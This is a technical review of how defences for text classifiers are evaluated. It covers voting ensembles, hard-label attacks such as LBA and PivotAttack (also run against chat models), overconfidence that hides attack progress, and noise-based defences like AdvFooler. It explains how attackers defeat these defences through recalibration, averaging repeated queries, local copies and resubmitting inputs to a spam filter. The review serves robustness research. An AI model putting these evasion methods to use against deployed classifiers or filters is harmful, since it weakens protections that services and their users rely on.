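### Whether hidden scores should count

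Li and colleagues recommend averaging logits to prove that a defence works. They consider it potentially unfair to compare voting ensembles with other defences, because in 2021 there was no effective way to attack a voting ensemble of text classifiers. Their recommendation lowers the score of RanMASK, an earlier defence that at least three of them helped develop. Moon and colleagues averaged logits in their main tests for a similar reason, saying that votes could give "a false impression about the robustness of RSMI".

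Research on images had already dealt with this problem differently. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) proposed voting after newer attacks had broken several ensembles that averaged their scores. The paper developed several attacks specifically for voting ensembles, all with full access to the models. Against these attacks, its ensemble kept 59.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. This result is much better evidence than high accuracy against an attack that can't read the output.

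Both text papers nevertheless expect voting to help in practice, where a system doesn't have to reveal its probabilities. Most commercial services return no confidence scores, according to *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). If an attacker can see only the predicted class, voting does make the attack harder, and a test with averaged logits gives the attacker information that the real system would withhold.

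Any classifier can withhold its scores. An undefended BERT that returns only the predicted class also stops TextFooler, and it does so without classifying 100 copies. Comparing an ensemble that withholds its scores with rivals that return theirs therefore credits the ensemble with a benefit that every rival could get by withholding its scores too. MaskPure's winner-only result of 85.8% has this problem, because it appears beside results for models that returned their probabilities to the attack.

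A tester could also let the ensemble decide by vote but give the attack access to the averaged logits. The attack would succeed only if it changed the class that wins the vote. This would test the system that the developer wants to deploy, but with an attacker who can see progress that doesn't show in the votes. Neither Li and colleagues nor Moon and colleagues report such a test.

### Attacks that need only the predicted class

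A hard-label attack is the right test for a system that really reveals only its answer. Most such attacks replace random words with synonyms until the class changes, then restore as many of the original words as they can while keeping the answer wrong. For example, random replacements might turn the review "Truly dull film, badly acted" again into "Really muted movie, sorely performed", which the classifier calls positive. The attack restores "truly", "film" and "acted" one at a time, and the answer stays positive. Restoring "dull" or "badly" would turn it back to negative, so "muted" and "sorely" stay. The result is "Truly muted film, sorely acted", the same text that TextFooler found using probabilities.

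LBA, introduced by Guo and colleagues, changes the second half of this procedure. Earlier hard-label attacks usually settle one word and move on, as greedy attacks do. LBA repeatedly picks an altered position at random, even one it has already revised, and proposes another synonym. Before querying the model, it estimates how promising the new text is from how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong answer so far, and from how fluent and close to the original the text is. It usually skips unpromising texts, but sometimes accepts one so that the search doesn't get stuck.

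Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset, based on the number of queries TextFooler normally needs. The table gives attack success rates against undefended BERT for the smallest and largest budgets, with 500 texts per dataset. TextFooler had access to BERT's output probabilities, but LBA did not.

| Dataset | Query budget | TextFooler | LBA | Words changed by LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
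| One-sentence film reviews | 50 | 14% | 91% | 14.0% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 150 | 73% | 95% | 12.1% |
| AG News | 100 | 16% | 78% | 14.3% |
| AG News | 300 | 56% | 88% | 12.7% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40% | 87% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75% | 93% | 3.7% |

Hiding the scores evidently doesn't protect an ordinary BERT. TextFooler does badly with small budgets because it uses much of them to rank words, whereas random replacement can change the model's answer within a few queries. All the hard-label attacks in the paper have the same success rate because they share the same random start. LBA improves on the older ones in the quality of the altered text. On AG News with 100 queries, it changes 14.3% of the words, while they change 25% to 39%.

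These success rates would be lower under the benchmark's limits, because Guo and colleagues set no modification cap and no minimum similarity. At the smallest budget, LBA's altered AG News texts have an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the originals. The benchmark's minimum of 0.84 is on a different scale and corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88, so many of these texts would probably fail it. Ten volunteers gave the correct class for 90.6% of LBA's altered IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of its one-sentence reviews, so in a good share of the successes on short texts, the altered text may no longer clearly belong to its original class.

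### Hard-label attacks on language models

Guo and colleagues also attacked three chat models at the smallest budgets. With 50 queries on one-sentence reviews, LBA succeeded on about 90% of texts against LLaMA 2 7B, 97% against Vicuna 7B and 72% against a model they call GPT-4o. With 200 queries on Yelp reviews, the rates were 63%, 75% and 51%. It is unclear which OpenAI model they attacked, because the version name they give belongs to a smaller text-to-speech model.

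Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, start from the original text instead of a badly altered one. Their attack looks for a small set of words that holds the answer in place, meaning that the class seldom changes when other words do. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first finds "great", then adds "character" because "great" alone isn't enough. The attack spends up to 80% of its budget on this search, giving more queries to the most promising sets, and then replaces the words it has found with near-synonyms. These are its success rates with 100 queries:

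| Model | Yelp | One-sentence film reviews | Amazon reviews | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, prompted | 39.8% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters, prompted | 16.1% | 44.1% | 21.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 32.1% | 6.5% | 46.2% |

Fine-tuning makes Qwen2.5 harder to attack on all four datasets. The highest figures in the table mean little, because the prompted models classify only 19.6% and 23.7% of unaltered Yahoo! questions correctly, and the attack can succeed only on those. All these language models are small by present standards, so we can't tell from these results how a leading model would do.

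PivotAttack's success rates are lower than LBA's, but the two papers used different rules. Both papers also ran LeapAttack, an older hard-label attack, against BERT on one-sentence film reviews with 100 queries. It succeeded on 94% of texts in Guo and colleagues' test and 38% in Liang and colleagues', most likely because Liang and colleagues limit the share of changed words, starting from a base of 10%. LeapAttack's successful texts had 17% of their words changed in the first test and 5% in the second. A query budget is therefore no more informative than a candidate count unless the paper also states its cap on the share of changed words.

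### The missing test on voting ensembles

Neither paper attacks a defended classifier, and no published study seems to have run LBA or PivotAttack against SAFER, RanMASK or any other voting ensemble. RanMASK with 5% masking would probably do badly, because it was hardly more robust than undefended BERT when its scores were visible, and a hard-label attack doesn't use the scores that voting hides.

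Heavy masking should hold up better, at least against small changes, because the certificate covers any attack that changes no more than the certified number of words. For over half of AG News texts, that number is at least five. LBA changes about six words in an average AG News text, just outside the guarantee, so only an experiment could show how many texts would withstand the attack.

SAFER's robustness to LBA is harder to predict. Random synonym swaps usually undo an attack made without them, as in Hauser and colleagues' tests, but LBA would query the whole ensemble and keep replacing words until the majority vote changed.

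PivotAttack would need some adaptation first. It begins by masking random words and drops any text whose predicted class rarely changes, assuming that an attack would fail. RanMASK is trained on masked texts, so masking may rarely change its predictions. The unmodified attack might therefore skip many texts whose class a well-chosen synonym could still change, and RanMASK would again appear more robust than it is.

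Computation is not a serious obstacle. With 100 copies per query and a budget of 100 queries per text, attacking 1,000 texts would take at most ten million classifications, less than a fifth of the number the benchmark used to test RanMASK against TextFooler.

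## Overconfident models that stop the attack from finding its way

Even a single classifier that returns full probabilities can hide an attack's progress, much as a vote does, if its probabilities are always so close to 0 or 1 that replacing a word hardly changes them. Such a classifier can score well under TextFooler while making exactly the same mistakes as an undefended one.

### Temperature and calibration

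A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(class) = exp(logit of the class / T) / (sum of exp(logit / T) over all classes)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the highest probability towards 100%, and a higher one evens the probabilities out. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the classifier assigns each text the same class whatever the temperature.

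A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the texts it labels with 80% confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy that doesn't require retraining the model is to choose the temperature that best fits its probabilities to a set of labelled texts.

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits:

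P(predicted class) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T))

Suppose a substitution cuts the gap from 4 to 3. At T = 1, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.953, which the attack can easily detect. At T = 0.1, the exact values are below 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. Neural networks commonly compute with 32-bit numbers, and the largest of these below 1 is about 0.99999994, so both probabilities round to exactly 1.0. The attack can't detect any change until the gap falls to about 1.7.

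This matters when an attack needs several steps. Suppose one substitution cuts the gap from 4 to 1.9 and a second takes it to −0.2, which changes the answer. At T = 1, the probability falls to 0.870 after the first substitution, so TextFooler keeps that substitution and succeeds with the second. At T = 0.1, the probability is still 1.0 after the first substitution, so TextFooler restores the original word and never tries the two together.

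A very high temperature also hides progress, though less completely. At T = 1,000,000, the same cut in the gap from 4 to 3 lowers the probability from 0.50000100 to 0.50000075, a change that a 32-bit number can only just record.

### One classifier, three sets of probabilities

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried both extremes on DeBERTa. They fine-tuned it on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of one-sentence film reviews, and ran four attacks with TextAttack's default settings. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over three training runs.

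| Output of the undefended model | Average confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.08% | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Sharpened (low temperature) | 99.98% | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Flattened (high temperature) | 50.00% | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |

The three versions give the same answer to every text, so clean accuracy is 88.96% in every row and worst-case accuracy must also be the same. Yet sharpening the output triples accuracy under TextFooler, while the best of four established training methods raised it only to 22.36%.

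The gain was larger still on AG News, where sharpening raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79% and flattening raised it to 59.17%. Sharpening only adds one division to an undefended classifier. Its 84.79% is far above FreeLB++'s score in the 2021 benchmark, although the two tests used different models and limits.

Sharpening helps much less against BAE, perhaps because many of BAE's successes need only one substitution. If replacing a single word changes the predicted class, the attack can find that substitution at any temperature. Many of BAE's substitutes may also change the meaning outright, as Hauser and colleagues' ratings suggest.

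To see how sharpening disrupts an attack, Raina and colleagues compared the importance rankings that the ordinary and sharpened models produce for the same text. The average correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The changed order probably explains only part of the disruption, since random order sometimes worked almost as well in Yoo and colleagues' tests. Any greedy attack also has to detect when a substitution it tries is useful, and a sharpened model's output often doesn't show this.

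### Overconfidence by accident

Few developers would sharpen a classifier's output to pass a test, but Raina and colleagues came across the problem while adapting to text a 2023 image defence called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Ordinary adversarial training updates the classifier using one damaging alteration of each training example, and an update that protects against that alteration can make others more harmful. DDi finds several alterations and combines their gradients into one update that should protect against all of them. The text version alters word embeddings, as FreeLB and PGD-K do.

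Under TextFooler, the DDi model kept 56.54% accuracy, but it also gave its answers an average confidence of 99.97%. Raina and colleagues traced this to a detail of the training procedure. In its simplest form, a training step moves the classifier's parameters θ against the gradient *g* of the loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. DDi first divides the gradient by its length:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × *g*

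normalised step: θ ← θ − η × *g* / ‖*g*‖

Removing the normalisation from DDi lowered average confidence to 96.98%, about the level of an ordinary model. Adding it to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised confidence from 97.08% to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 47.22%.

These experiments identify the cause, but the paper doesn't explain the mechanism. Normalisation likely keeps training updates from shrinking as the classifier becomes more confident. For a correctly classified text, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logit gap has size 1 − P, where P is the probability of the true class. This is 0.4 at P = 0.6 but only 0.001 at P = 0.999, so in ordinary training, texts that are already classified confidently have little further effect. Normalisation scales that small gradient up to the same length as any other. A batch of easy texts then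 changes the classifier as much as a batch of mistakes, and the simplest way to reduce the loss on easy texts is to push their logits even further apart.

The results for gradient clipping fit this explanation. Clipping shortens gradients above a set length and leaves shorter ones unchanged. With clipping in place of normalisation, the DDi model's average confidence was 97.16%.

### Two ways to restore the signal

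An attacker can undo the effect of overconfidence by choosing a new temperature, attacking the rescaled model and submitting the resulting texts to the original. Every text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original, because the two models always predict the same class.

The first way to choose the temperature is ordinary calibration. The attacker takes labelled texts that the attack won't use and finds the temperature that makes their true classes most probable:

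Tₐ = the T that minimises the sum of −log P(true class; T)

The table shows what this does to accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | Average confidence | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.08% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Undefended, sharpened output | 99.98% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Undefended, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| PGD-K | 97.56% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
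| PGD-K, gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| DDi | 99.97% | 56.54% | 18.36% |

After calibration, every overconfident model is within a point of the undefended one. Calibration doesn't remove the small gain from PGD-K without normalisation, or the gain from FreeLB. The illusion of robustness therefore comes from extreme confidence and doesn't affect adversarial training in general. Ordinary overconfidence doesn't cause it either. The undefended model classifies 89% of reviews correctly with an average confidence of 97%, and calibrating it changes almost nothing.

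Raina and colleagues report the same collapse for ASCC, from 54.32% to 15.13%, but this is weaker evidence. The calibrated results for ASCC with normalisation match the results for ASCC without it to two decimal places under all four attacks, including the spreads. Two separately trained sets of models are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the same figures may have been reported twice.

Testing without calibration can also lead a developer to choose the wrong settings. Raina and colleagues varied how many alterations DDi combines and how many steps it takes to find each one. Under PWWS, the undefended model keeps 20.42%.

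| Alterations | Steps | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61.07% | 23.08% |
| 3 | 5 | 55.53% | 31.08% |
| 3 | 7 | 40.06% | 31.21% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.59% | 28.08% |
| 5 | 7 | 31.68% | 29.92% |

The DDi setting that scores highest on the standard test has almost no real gain and does worst after calibration. With more steps, DDi has a real gain of about eight to eleven points, but its lower score on the standard test obscures this.

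In the second repair, the attacker searches directly for the temperature that helps the attack most. The attacker runs an attack on held-out texts at one temperature, measures the model's accuracy under attack, and then tries another temperature. Accuracy is high at both extremes and low in between, so a standard method for finding a minimum needs only a few tries. Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug in this search and allowed ten rounds. The temperature they found also worked for the other attacks.

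Underconfident models need this second method. For the flattened model, accuracy under TextFooler was 20.98% before calibration and 21.89% after it, while the direct search lowered it to 17.82%. Under DeepWordBug, accuracy was 31.52% with calibration and 21.98% with the direct search.

Raina and colleagues suggest that calibration fails here because the right temperature must lie between 0 and 1, whereas for an overconfident model it can be any number above 1. The flat loss is probably a more important reason. When all the probabilities are within about a millionth of 50%, a small change in temperature hardly alters them, so the gradient is almost zero and the temperature search gets stuck, for the same reason as the attack. Calibration barely changed the average confidence, which was 50.00007% before and 50.00004% after.

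The direct search takes longer and sends many similar queries, which the owner of an online service might notice and block. Calibration needs only the classifier's output on ordinary texts. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend calibration as the minimum for any test of robustness. Calibration might also help explain the AdvFooler paper's AG News baseline. If that undefended BERT was extremely confident, calibration should remove much of the difference from the 2021 benchmark.

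Both methods assume that the attacker can see the logits. Unrounded probabilities would often work too, because only the winning class's probability rounds to 1.0. In the example at T = 0.1, the other class's probability rises from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. A 32-bit number can store both values, and an attacker can recover the logit gap by taking their logarithms.

If the service rounds its probabilities to a few decimals, this no longer works, but a hard-label attack still does. Such an attack uses only the predicted class, so it behaves identically against the sharpened and unsharpened models. Sharpening BERT's output would therefore have made no difference to LBA's success rates.

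### Why borrowed examples are a weaker test

To avoid using temperatures, a tester might attack an ordinary model and submit the altered texts to the suspect one. Raina and colleagues tried this on DDi.

| Test of DDi | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | 39.18% | 56.54% | 61.07% | 66.73% |
| Texts made against the undefended model | 48.91% | 52.47% | 50.00% | 48.53% |
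| Direct attack after calibration | 31.80% | 18.36% | 23.08% | 22.89% |

Under TextFooler, the borrowed texts lower DDi's accuracy by only four points, whereas calibration lowers it by 38. As in Moraffah and colleagues' tests, the attack stops once it has fooled the undefended model, and a separately trained classifier often still gets the text right. A tester who relied on borrowed texts would conclude that DDi had nearly tripled the model's robustness. If a model differed from the original only in temperature, borrowed texts would fool it as often as they fool the original, but a tester can't know in advance that this is the only difference.

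Researchers had already found this kind of failure in image classifiers. Attacks on images usually follow the gradient of the loss, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can make this gradient useless without removing the images that fool it. The defence may include a step with no gradient or a numerically wrong one, add randomness, or run such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on such effects, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The rounding in an overconfident text classifier most resembles the numerical errors. Athalye and colleagues also gave five warning signs, one of which is that an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it. DDi shows something similar,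 because borrowed texts do more damage than the direct attack in three of the four columns. The borrowed texts are a poor measure of DDi's robustness, but they show that the direct attack is failing. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, after other researchers had begun to treat it as proof.

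### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues then asked whether temperature could produce a gain that calibration doesn't remove. They divided the logits by 200 during training but not at test time. The high temperature evens out the probabilities, so the classifier needs logits that are much further apart to reach the same loss. These logits make it extremely confident at the normal temperature.

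Without calibration, this model kept 56.62% accuracy under TextFooler. Calibration reduced that to 26.83%, compared with 18.79% for a calibrated model trained at the normal temperature, so about 8 points of the apparent 38-point gain were real. The gains under the other attacks were 3.4 points for BAE, 10.1 for PWWS and 14.1 for DeepWordBug. Both models used gradient normalisation, which limited the loss of clean accuracy (from 88.56% to 87.55%).

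The 26.83% varies a good deal between training runs, with a spread of 4.57 points. But accuracy under TextFooler was also above 18.79% at every other temperature tried (23.14% to 25.02% at temperatures of 10, 20, 100 and 2,000), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. High-temperature training also helped when combined with other methods. For instance, it raised PGD-K's calibrated accuracy from 17.73% to 24.55%.

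Raina and colleagues suggest that the wider gaps between logits put each text further from the point where the answer changes. That can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 widens the gaps just as much, but it also makes each substitution move the logits 100 times as far, so it gives no protection. For the gain to be real, training must have widened the gaps relative to the movements that substitutions cause, and they don't explain how that happens.

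The benefit of a higher training temperature also depends on the data. On MRPC's sentence pairs, a training temperature of 10 raised calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 38.83% to 43.92%, but 50 lowered it to 31.88%. On AG News with the full training set, every higher temperature lowered calibrated accuracy, which fell from 29.46% at the normal temperature to 23.50% at 20. With only 10,000 training texts, a temperature of 10 raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%. Raina and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. A developer would have to try several temperatures on their own task and calibrate the model before every test.

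### TTSO++ in the 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin included high-temperature training in their 2025 benchmark. They call Raina and colleagues' method TTSO, train at a temperature of 10, and add a version of their own, TTSO++, in which the temperature depends on how uncertain the classifier is about each text:

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely. The paper says in one passage that a text the classifier is uncertain about should get a lower temperature, and in another that it should get a higher one. The formula gives it a higher one.

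The adjustment is very small. With two classes, entropy measured in natural logarithms can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Raina and colleagues got almost the same accuracy under TextFooler at temperatures of 10 and 20 (23.23% and 23.14%), so it's doubtful that a change of 0.35 could matter. TTSO++ still beat TTSO in all 24 comparisons on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by between 0.2 and 4 points. Wang and Lin attribute this gain to adjusting the temperature for each text, but they didn't test that explanation by comparing TTSO++ with a constant temperature of 10.35.

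Both versions are far ahead of the other defences in the benchmark. These are accuracies under TextFooler on the same one-sentence film reviews that Raina and colleagues used:

| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.94% | 6.75% | 9.94% |
| PGD-K | 12.85% | 6.29% | 5.35% |
| Label smoothing | 13.60% | 20.83% | 17.45% |
| TTSO | 35.27% | 42.40% | 47.84% |
| TTSO++ | 38.09% | 43.39% | 49.44% |

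Training at a high temperature is one way to create the illusion of robustness, as the fall from 56.62% to 26.83% shows, so Raina and colleagues calibrated their high-temperature models before attacking them. Wang and Lin say that TTSO and TTSO++ succeed because they counteract the illusion, but their 2025 paper doesn't describe any such calibration.

Raina and colleagues also trained at a temperature of 10, so the two papers' results under TextFooler can be compared:

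| Model and dataset | Raina and colleagues, calibrated | Gain | Wang and Lin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 21.01% → 25.88% | 4.9 | 3.94% → 35.27% | 31.3 |
| DeBERTa, film reviews | 18.79% → 23.23% | 4.4 | 9.94% → 47.84% | 37.9 |
| DeBERTa, MRPC | 38.83% → 43.92% | 5.1 | 2.96% → 50.78% | 47.8 |

The gains in the 2025 benchmark are six to nine times as large. The comparison is rough, because the undefended models score very differently in the two papers, even though both used TextAttack's defaults. Part of the difference could come from how each group trained its models. But the 2025 figures are much closer to Raina and colleagues' uncalibrated result than to their calibrated ones, so most of the reported gain probably does not reflect real robustness.

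Calibration could change the ranking of the defences as well as the size of their gains. Label smoothing discourages extreme confidence by training a classifier towards slightly less than 100% for the correct class, so its score is less likely to depend on overconfidence hindering the attack's search. It improved BERT by 9.7 points on the film reviews, about twice the calibrated gain that Raina and colleagues found for high-temperature training. If TTSO's gain in the 2025 benchmark is similarly small after calibration, label smoothing may be the better defence on that dataset. Wang and Lin could test this without retraining by fitting one temperature to each existing model on its validation texts and running the attacks again.

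## A defence that adds random noise at every query

An overconfident classifier's scores barely move during an attack, which hides the attack's progress. AdvFooler, which Hoang and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024, makes the scores fluctuate instead. It adds fresh random noise inside the classifier at every query, so the attack can't separate the effect of a replaced word from that of the noise.

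### How noise disturbs the attack

BERT processes a text in layers, and each layer passes lists of numbers to the next. AdvFooler adds random noise to entries in these lists, drawing it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ν. This needs no training, so a developer can add it to an already trained classifier. Hoang and colleagues choose the largest ν that lowers clean accuracy by at most about 1%. On AG News, they report a drop of 0.53 points to 93.67%. The revised paper also lists the undefended model's accuracy as 95.14%, but a 0.53-point drop is consistent only with the 94.20% listed in the first version.

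Their theorem covers noise at a single layer. If the noise is small, a word's measured importance follows a normal distribution centred on its original importance. They give the variance as:

ν × (‖∇g(full text)‖ + ‖∇g(text without the word)‖)

Here g is the true class's logit as a function of that layer's output, and ‖∇g‖ is the length of its gradient, which measures how steeply the logit changes. Both lengths should be squared. If the logit rises by 5 for every unit of noise, noise with variance ν gives the logit a variance of 25ν, not 5ν. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) squares the length in the matching calculation for images, and the two papers share three authors. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion that more noise makes the ranking less reliable, but it would mislead anyone who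 used the formula to calculate how much noise an attacker faces.

For TextFooler, only the second term affects the ranking. The attack scores the full text once and compares the score after each deletion with that score, so an error in the full-text score shifts every word's importance by the same amount.

Noise also disturbs the choice of substitutes, which the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose all 50 candidates for a word are harmless and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the 50 readings will be about 0.22 too low on average, so the attack keeps a useless substitute and uses one of its permitted changes on it.

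### Results with single readings

Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler under the 2021 benchmark's limits. These are the results for BERT under TextFooler:

| Dataset | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, AdvFooler | Queries, undefended | Queries, AdvFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 36.8% | 50.1% | 317 | 701 |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 49.1% | 439 | 2,759 |

AdvFooler adds little running time. BERT classified the IMDB test set in 75 seconds without a defence and 77 seconds with AdvFooler. SAFER took 1,772 seconds, about 23 times as long as AdvFooler, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 50.5%, only 1.4 points higher than AdvFooler's. AdvFooler also works on top of adversarial training, raising FreeLB's accuracy from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB.

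The results depend heavily on where the noise is added. The BERT figures in the main table come from adding noise only to the attention output for one special token, which starts every text and is used by the classifier for its final answer. Hoang and colleagues also tried four other placements, which kept between 25.6% and 30.2% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler. The main table reports the best of the five, which beat the next best by 19 points. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but a developer who added noise to the numbers representing every word should expect a much smaller benefit.

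They also checked that the noisy scores remain meaningful by measuring the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On AG News, this gap was 3.9% for undefended BERT and 2.3% with AdvFooler. Given the 3.9% gap, undefended BERT's average confidence was at most about 99%, below the 99.9% or more of Raina and colleagues' overconfident models. Extreme confidence is therefore unlikely to explain this BERT's unusually high score under attack.

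### Averaging repeated queries

Hoang and colleagues assume that small noise leaves the classifier's average output unchanged, and conclude that any text that fools the original classifier also fools AdvFooler. If so, the defence makes successful alterations harder to find but eliminates none of them. An attacker can counter the noise by submitting each text several times and averaging the scores.

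Suppose two words differ by 0.05 in importance, and each word's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With *n* readings of each, the chance of ranking the two words in the wrong order is:

P(wrong order) = Φ(−0.05 / (0.1 × √(2/*n*)))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. One reading gives the wrong order about 36% of the time, and the average of 25 readings does so about 4% of the time.

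For an AG News text of 44 words, scoring each one-word deletion 25 times takes 1,100 queries, half of the benchmark's cap of 2,200. The other half is enough to score 44 substitutions 25 times each, which doesn't cover all 50 candidates for a single word. A query cap can therefore protect a random defence by leaving the attack too few queries to average out the noise. Li and colleagues set the cap for an attack that scores each text once, so it is too low for a classifier whose scores vary.

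The noise protects long texts even better. If a review has five times as many words and the differences in importance are a fifth as large, the attacker needs 25 times as many readings per word. Ranking the words then takes 125 times as many queries, while the cap is only five times as high.

In their limitations section, Hoang and colleagues say they didn't consider an attacker who repeats queries to estimate word importance. However, an appendix tests attacks that average over the noise, once with the usual query budget and once with ten times as many queries. The table compares BERT's accuracy under these attacks with its accuracy under the ordinary ones.

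| Defence and attack | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, single readings | 35.2% | 36.8% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| AdvFooler, single readings | 50.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% | 49.1% |
| AdvFooler, averaging, usual budget | 72.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the budget | 40.5% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 41.2% |

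With the usual query budget, averaging makes the attack much weaker, because it runs out of queries before it has tried enough substitutions. A tester who ran only this version would find that AdvFooler has 70.2% accuracy under attack on AG News, 20 points more than against the ordinary TextFooler.

With ten times the budget, AdvFooler's lead over undefended BERT on AG News shrinks from 13.3 points to 4.2 under TextFooler and from 14.9 to 5.3 under TextBugger. The 4.2-point lead is about the size of the margin of error. The extra queries alone can't explain the smaller leads, since the ordinary TextFooler used only 701 of its 2,200 queries and a higher limit would have made little difference.

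On IMDB, AdvFooler keeps most of its lead, about 29 points under either attack. The appendix gives AdvFooler's ordinary result under TextFooler as 40.7% instead of 49.1%, probably because someone copied the main table's figure for BERT-ATTACK by mistake. Hoang and colleagues don't state how many readings the attack averaged. If the number was the same for both datasets, it may have been too small for long reviews, where single words matter less. Or the noise may make BERT's average answer on long reviews more robust, contrary to the paper's assumption. Repeating the test with more and more readings would show whether accuracy on IMDB keeps falling.

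Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical value against AdvFooler. That is reasonable for a service that enforces a strict query limit, but in this test the limit provides much of the protection. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* sets no query limit, because a lower limit raises accuracy under attack and the aim was to test the defences under the hardest conditions.

An attacker may also avoid the limit by working on a local copy of the classifier. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* argues that a realistic attacker would do this, because a website could easily spot hundreds of nearly identical queries. The paper proposes a defence that classifies random samples of a text, and tests it against an attacker who doesn't know about the sampling and against one who includes it in the local copy. On a local copy, repeated queries take only computing time, and the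 attacker can switch the randomness off.

Hoang and colleagues ran HotFlip, an attack that picks word swaps using the model's gradients, with and without AdvFooler's noise. When HotFlip attacked the noisy classifier directly, AdvFooler kept 60.8% accuracy on AG News and 84.4% on IMDB. When HotFlip attacked plain BERT and they submitted the resulting texts to AdvFooler, accuracy was 48.3% and 77.3%. The attack therefore worked better on both datasets when it ignored the defence. As with the overconfident DDi model, this is a sign that the direct attack is failing.

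### Counting one lucky error as a success

Random noise can also make a defence look worse than it is, because TextFooler stops at the first wrong answer. Suppose the classifier mislabels each submitted text on one noise draw in a thousand. Over 701 queries, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰¹, or about 50%. Any such error counts as a successful attack, even though the classifier would label the same text correctly on almost any other draw.

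This problem can be serious when RanMASK and SAFER classify only one random copy of each text. Hoang and colleagues tested both this way on ordinary BERT. RanMASK's accuracy on AG News fell to 0% under all three attacks, far below that of undefended BERT. BERT had not been trained on heavily masked texts, so the masking alone probably caused many errors, and the attack needed only one to succeed.

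Whether a lucky error should count depends on what the attacker needs. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider someone who resubmits the same input until the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier is right with probability *p* on each try, it is right on all N tries with probability:

P(no error in N tries) = *p*ᴺ

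A spam filter that adds fresh noise to each query and catches a message 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of catching all 100 identical copies. If the spammer needs only one copy to get through, a single chance error is enough. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness of random classifiers the "Nag Factor". A filter that used the same noise every time would give all 100 copies the same answer. In Lucas and colleagues' tests on images, a voting ensemble with fresh noise became less accurate as the number of tries grew, while a version with fixed noise did not.

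A text that fools the classifier on one draw of the noise in a thousand is nearly useless to someone posting a single product review. Nguyen and colleagues' definition suits this case because they count an attack as successful only if the classifier's average output for the altered input is wrong.

A tester can apply that definition by classifying each supposedly successful text again with fresh noise. When Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler against a hard-label attack, they classified every final text five times and took the most common answer. Accuracy under attack was 58.3% for undefended BERT and 78.8%, 83.3% and 85.7% for AdvFooler at three increasing levels of noise.

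Five draws are enough to remove most chance errors. If the classifier mislabels a text on 10% of draws, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. The majority is less reliable for borderline texts. A text that the classifier mislabels on 60% of draws still has a 32% chance of being counted as correctly classified, and reducing that chance to 2% would take about 100 draws.

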